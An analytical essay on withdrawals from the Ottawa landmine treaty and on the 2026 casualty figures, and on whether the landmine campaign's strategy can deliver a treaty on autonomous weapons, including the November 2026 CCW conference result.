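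The ICRC replied that governments wrote the treaty for wartime, so the danger of war is a poor reason to abandon it. It repeated its older argument that the mines' harm to civilians far exceeds their military value. Raymond Johansen, head of Norwegian People's Aid, went further in *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. He said that the mines have very limited use in modern war and that almost all their victims are civilians.

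The ICRC is right that the treaty's members accepted a ban meant to hold whatever the enemy does. But a Finnish general would have estimated the chance of having to keep that promise under attack very differently in 2012, when Finland joined, than in 2025. Even so, a border with Russia doesn't by itself decide whether a country leaves the treaty, since Norway has one too and has stayed in.

The departures already have practical consequences. According to Norwegian People's Aid, Poland plans to buy close to 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland has announced plans to make a million from 2028. If all of Poland's are anti-personnel mines, Poland alone will acquire roughly a quarter as many as all the treaty's members have destroyed. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes the Finnish plan as a restart of domestic production,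 so the treaty had at least stopped production there.

The treaty also constrains countries that have left it. Finland still has to work around it because its neighbours remain members. Sweden interprets its own obligations strictly, so its forces can't plan or operate alongside Finnish anti-personnel mines without legal risk. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) describes this problem in NATO's multinational units.

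The remaining members responded mildly in public. At their December 2025 meeting, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage".

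This military complaint is serious, but it is a weak legal argument. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the words "never under any circumstances" leave little room to infer one. If a member at war could suspend its obligations, the rule against leaving during a war would be pointless. The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension at the same December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and asked Ukraine to "further engage" with them.

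Ukraine's case may damage the treaty more than the five withdrawals do. Estonia and the other four followed the exit procedure, and the treaty still binds the remaining members. Ukraine is still a member, but Landmine Monitor 2026 found that it had been using mines. The other members cannot force it to stop, and few want to punish a country that Russia invaded.

### Reading the casualty figures

Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020 and a tenth more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad gives 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 whose fate is unclear. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose status the researchers knew, but the true civilian share may be lower because armies at war rarely publish their mine casualties. Half of the civilians of known age were children.

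The total covers more than the weapon the treaty bans. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), the total includes mines of all types, cluster munition remnants and other explosives left over from war. Some of the mines are improvised. The treaty bans these too if a person's presence or contact sets them off, but it binds governments, not the armed groups that make most of them.

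Where the casualties occur matters even more. Myanmar had 1,891 in 2025 and Syria had 1,602, together just over half of the world total. Neither country belongs to the treaty, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* (2025) points out. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50%, largely because people returned home after the Assad government fell in late 2024. "Syria is huge, but it is a post-war crisis," Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the Monitor's authors, said in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

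The count also depends on who is able to collect it. In June 2026 the Monitor's preliminary figure for Myanmar was 745, and by November it was 1,891. Both figures cover the same year, and the second is higher because researchers had found more of the victims.

The total can therefore rise even while the treaty works among its members. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and people in the cleared countries no longer appear in the tables. But clearance is slowing. Member states cleared about 388 square kilometres in 2025, 18% less than the year before.

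The Monitor's record of new mine use is more worrying for the treaty than its casualty total. Besides Russia, Myanmar and Ukraine, it includes North Korea and Iran, as well as armed groups in twelve countries from Colombia to Togo. The Monitor also reports evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both treaty members, although its researchers could not confirm who had laid them.

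The withdrawals can hardly have affected the 2025 figures, because none took effect before December. If the five states lay new mines, the civilian casualties may come years later.

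## Can the landmine campaign's method work for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against killer robots modelled their campaign on the one against landmines. Human Rights Watch, which helped to launch the ICBL in 1992, took up autonomous weapons twenty years later. With ICRAC and others, it founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty on these weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, counted 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020 and wrote that veterans of the mine and cluster-munition campaigns were planning the coalition's strategy.

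The campaign against autonomous weapons began among academics, whereas field workers and surgeons had started the landmine campaign. A group of scholars formed ICRAC in 2009, and Bolton wrote about it with C. C. Mitchell in a 2020 book chapter, *When Scientists Become Activists*. Drawing on that chapter, Rosert and Sauer write that ICRAC spent the years from 2010 to 2013 alerting other experts. They add that the issue gained political traction only once Human Rights Watch adopted it. Scientists could explain to diplomats what the software might do, but they could not show injuries the weapon had caused them, as the landmine survivor Tun Channareth did in Geneva.

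Campaigners against autonomous weapons chose to act before the crisis, a lesson they drew from landmines. The Ottawa Treaty came after decades of amputations, and its members are still clearing land. Banning a weapon before armies buy it in quantity would prevent casualties and save the cost of clearance. But campaigners must ask governments to act without the kind of evidence of harm that persuaded them in 1997.

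Bolton's comparison with mines partly fills this gap, since it gives the campaign real victims to talk about. A similar comparison has worked before. Campaigners called cluster munitions "de facto landmines", and in 2008 governments banned them too. An unexploded bomblet injures a farmer much as a mine does, but a drone that finds its own target and explodes on it usually leaves nothing comparable in the soil.

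By 2026 drones were doing plenty of harm, but people still controlled most of them. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, and adds that humans remained in control, though very remotely. A rule requiring human control would not by itself have saved those civilians. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not spread widely.

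In 2020, Bolton argued that military powers were using the CCW's consensus rule to delay, and that the law should secure meaningful human control over weapons. Most of this is common ground in the criticism that follows, which is about how to achieve such a law.

### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

Elvira Rosert is a political scientist in Hamburg, and Sauer is a member of ICRAC, so this is advice from sympathisers. They compare Stop Killer Robots with two successful campaigns, one against anti-personnel mines and one against lasers designed to blind soldiers. They look at how each campaign described its issue, which actors it mobilised and which institution it worked through. They think Stop Killer Robots copied the earlier campaigns in all three respects, and that this suits its choice of actors but not its description of the issue or its choice of institution.

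A campaign needs a message that is simple, concrete and frightening. "Mines maim civilians" and "blinding is cruel" both meet this test. "Killer robots" attracts journalists, but it sounds like science fiction, and opponents of a ban have used that to call the discussion premature. Autonomous weapons also don't cause a characteristic injury, such as a lost leg or lost sight, because a warhead does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target.

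The legal argument is also weaker than it was for mines. Campaigners first argued that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. That may change as sensors and software improve, and Rosert and Sauer expect that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the laws of war at least as well as remotely operated ones. If that happens, a campaign based on the machines' mistakes would lose its argument.

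Their most serious objection is that autonomy is a function, not a class of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and soldiers can vary how much of it they use from task to task. Some weapons that governments have long accepted already have it. Close-range defence systems have engaged targets without a human decision for decades, and the Harpy, a drone that loiters until it finds a target, selects and attacks by itself. A blanket ban on autonomous weapons would therefore either cover equipment that armies will not give up or depend on a definition that nobody can agree on.

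This objection defeats a blanket ban, but it overstates the contrast with mines. The Ottawa Treaty also bans a function, since it allows command-detonated mines. Governments have therefore already written a workable ban based on how a weapon is triggered, though not one based on a feature that inspectors can't see. An inspector can see a tripwire, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and inspectors may not be able to tell from its wreckage who or what chose the target.

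Rosert and Sauer found much to praise in the actors behind the campaign against autonomous weapons. It had experts, public figures, favourable polls, and the support of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, whose backing tends to decide whether governments take up a humanitarian arms issue. But it had too little support from governments. Only 30 CCW members supported a ban in 2020, and as a rule of thumb, a new norm needs about a third of all states before others follow quickly. Norway, which had led on cluster munitions, and Canada, which had led on mines, were fairly quiet, and supporters in the global South had not managed to form a coalition with Western states.

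That part of the criticism is less true now. By November 2026, about 98 states, roughly half the UN's membership, backed a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had jointly proposed negotiations, and the group includes countries on both sides of the divide Rosert and Sauer described. Norway was also asking for a strong mandate. The campaign still lacks a government willing to do what Canada did in 1996.

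### What they recommend instead

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to talk less about indiscriminate harm and more about human dignity, which they think a machine violates when it makes a life-and-death decision, however accurately. The ICRC now makes this argument too. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the ethical problem is not "something that you can fix with better technology". But the argument, like Asaro's objection, also applies to the anti-tank mines that Sauer later defended.

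They would also replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep human control over the use of force. This duty would apply to any weapon, so negotiators would not need to decide which machines count as killer robots. Stop Killer Robots had begun to move toward this approach by 2019. But the duty leaves open the hard question of how much control is enough. Nearly all diplomats could endorse "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced by Article 36, partly because each could read it differently. A pilot approving every strike and a commander approving a six-hour search by a swarm might both claim to exercise such control.

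Their last proposal is to stay in the CCW but decide by vote instead of by consensus. They argue that consensus is a tradition the convention does not require, so members could in theory vote. This would keep the United States and Russia in the negotiations while removing their veto. The result would not bind them, because CCW members choose which protocols to join. A protocol adopted by vote might therefore have much the same members as a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and the first attempt to call a vote would probably start a long fight over procedure.

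### The precedent of blinding lasers

The laser ban is the campaign's best counterexample to the claim that governments never prohibit a weapon before they use it. The ICRC took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years, while about thirty countries were showing interest in military lasers. CCW members adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in October 1995, before armies had introduced them as a regular weapon. This remains the CCW's only outright ban on a weapon before its regular use, and the only ban its members have negotiated there.

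The protocol on blinding lasers also helps with the problem of autonomy as a function. Soldiers use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, communicate and train. The protocol does not restrict these uses. It forbids only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, a narrow wording that the United States and Britain had wanted. The ICRC's proposal would similarly ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the CCW's 2026 conference, described its next task as working out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate.

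The politics of the laser ban are much less encouraging. It passed by consensus because the United States changed sides, adopted its own policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter. Armies gave up lasers designed to blind people but kept lasers for other uses. Autonomy offers them more than blinding lasers did: cheaper operations with fewer people, weapons that keep working when an enemy cuts the radio link, and reactions faster than any operator's. The laser ban is good evidence that an early, partial ban can be drafted and adopted, but it offers little guidance on what to do when two major powers refuse.

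### From expert meetings to the 2026 conference

The CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, a year after a UN special rapporteur had raised them in the Human Rights Council. It held three informal expert meetings and, from 2017, convened a formal group of government experts. For years the group could discuss and report but not prepare a treaty. In 2023 CCW members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The Dutch chair turned these elements into a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from it. A year later more than 70 countries supported using it as a basis.

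Supporters then disagreed mainly about speed. The seven-country group wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and the vote that followed. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no.

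The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Swissinfo put the number at nearly 100, in a report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, naming the United States, Russia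 and Israel.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and gives some of the details only as reported. The majority had started the week planning to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday night it gave up the word "protocol" in stages. In the draft at about two in the morning, members were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Thöni confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate",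 but did not name them.

The 128 members now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could be a binding protocol, voluntary guidelines or a mixture. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered-down.

The loss of the word "negotiate" matters less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Even if Russia had accepted it, Russia could still have blocked the finished protocol in 2028, because that too would have needed consensus. The words "by consensus" matter more. They write into the mandate the custom that Rosert and Sauer hoped members would abandon, which makes a vote before 2028 harder to justify. Still, "negotiate" would have given the majority a clear test of whether the talks had failed. If governments set out to write a treaty and one of them blocks it, everyone can see that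 the attempt has failed, whereas they can hardly fail to elaborate something of unspecified legal force.

### Leaving the CCW, in 1996 and now

The mine-ban states could point to a clear failure in May 1996, when the CCW finished its weak protocol on mines, and no further talks stood in the way of a better agreement. For autonomous weapons, however, the CCW scheduled two more years of work in November 2026, so a government that starts separate talks now will have to explain to its allies why it didn't wait for the result.

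Ninety-eight states agree that rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. By comparison, Lloyd Axworthy had 50 states at his Ottawa conference on landmines, and only 25 had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo to ban them. But the mine-ban states had already agreed on what they wanted and could state it in one sentence. The 98 have a long draft to work from and still have much to settle about which weapons to prohibit and what human control requires.

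The next step in the landmine campaign was Axworthy's 1996 invitation, which set a date. As of early December 2026, no government seems to have publicly offered to host separate negotiations on autonomous weapons or asked the General Assembly to open them. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September meeting in New York where ministers and UN officials were still calling for talks to begin inside the CCW, and the October resolution made the same request. Løvold concludes that willing states must now go elsewhere but names none that intends to. Two weeks without an offer is weak evidence, though, because Axworthy's invitation came five months after the mine protocol, and the same interval would run to April 2027.

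The last step in the mine campaign was to change the negotiating rules, and a new host could copy the ones used in Oslo. Another route is the General Assembly, which decides by vote. It convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, over the objections of the states that have them. But the 163 votes in October do not guarantee a majority for a similar conference on autonomous weapons. Those governments asked the CCW to negotiate an instrument, and some may have done so because Russia and the United States are parties to the CCW.

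Supporters can use both forums. Many countries belong to both the CCW's mine protocol and the Ottawa Treaty. A group of states could keep working in the CCW until 2028 while drafting a stronger agreement outside it. But small foreign ministries have few disarmament diplomats and might struggle to staff both efforts.

### What a treaty could do without Washington and Moscow

A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave them free to build and use autonomous weapons. It could still bind its members' armies and complicate joint operations with forces outside it, as Sweden has found with Finnish mines. Members could also refuse to export such weapons or key components, and make it a crime for their firms to sell them. Criminalizing sales may matter more than it did for mines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that even criminal groups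 can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. That availability would also limit what export controls could achieve.

A treaty would also produce an agreed definition of human control. Governments that did not sign could still use the definition in their military manuals, and arms manufacturers that wanted to sell to members would have to design weapons that met it.

Stigma will probably be weaker against autonomous weapons than it was against mines. It worked best on armies that could manage without the weapon, and autonomous weapons look useful to the very armies that oppose a treaty. Stigma also depends on catching the offender. Experts could identify the American mines in Iran from photographs, but to establish that a drone attacked without human approval, investigators would probably need its software, its logs or a witness from the unit that launched it. A government accused of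 breaking the norm could say that an operator had approved the attack.

Countries that feel threatened by Russia would be the hardest to keep in a treaty banning autonomous weapons. A government that gave up these weapons while its neighbour deployed them would face the kind of pressure that led Finland to leave the mine ban, perhaps within a few years of signing. Such a government would give up less under a treaty that banned only weapons that target people and allowed human-supervised autonomous defences against missiles, drones and tanks. But that treaty would not cover most of the weapons that armies now want.
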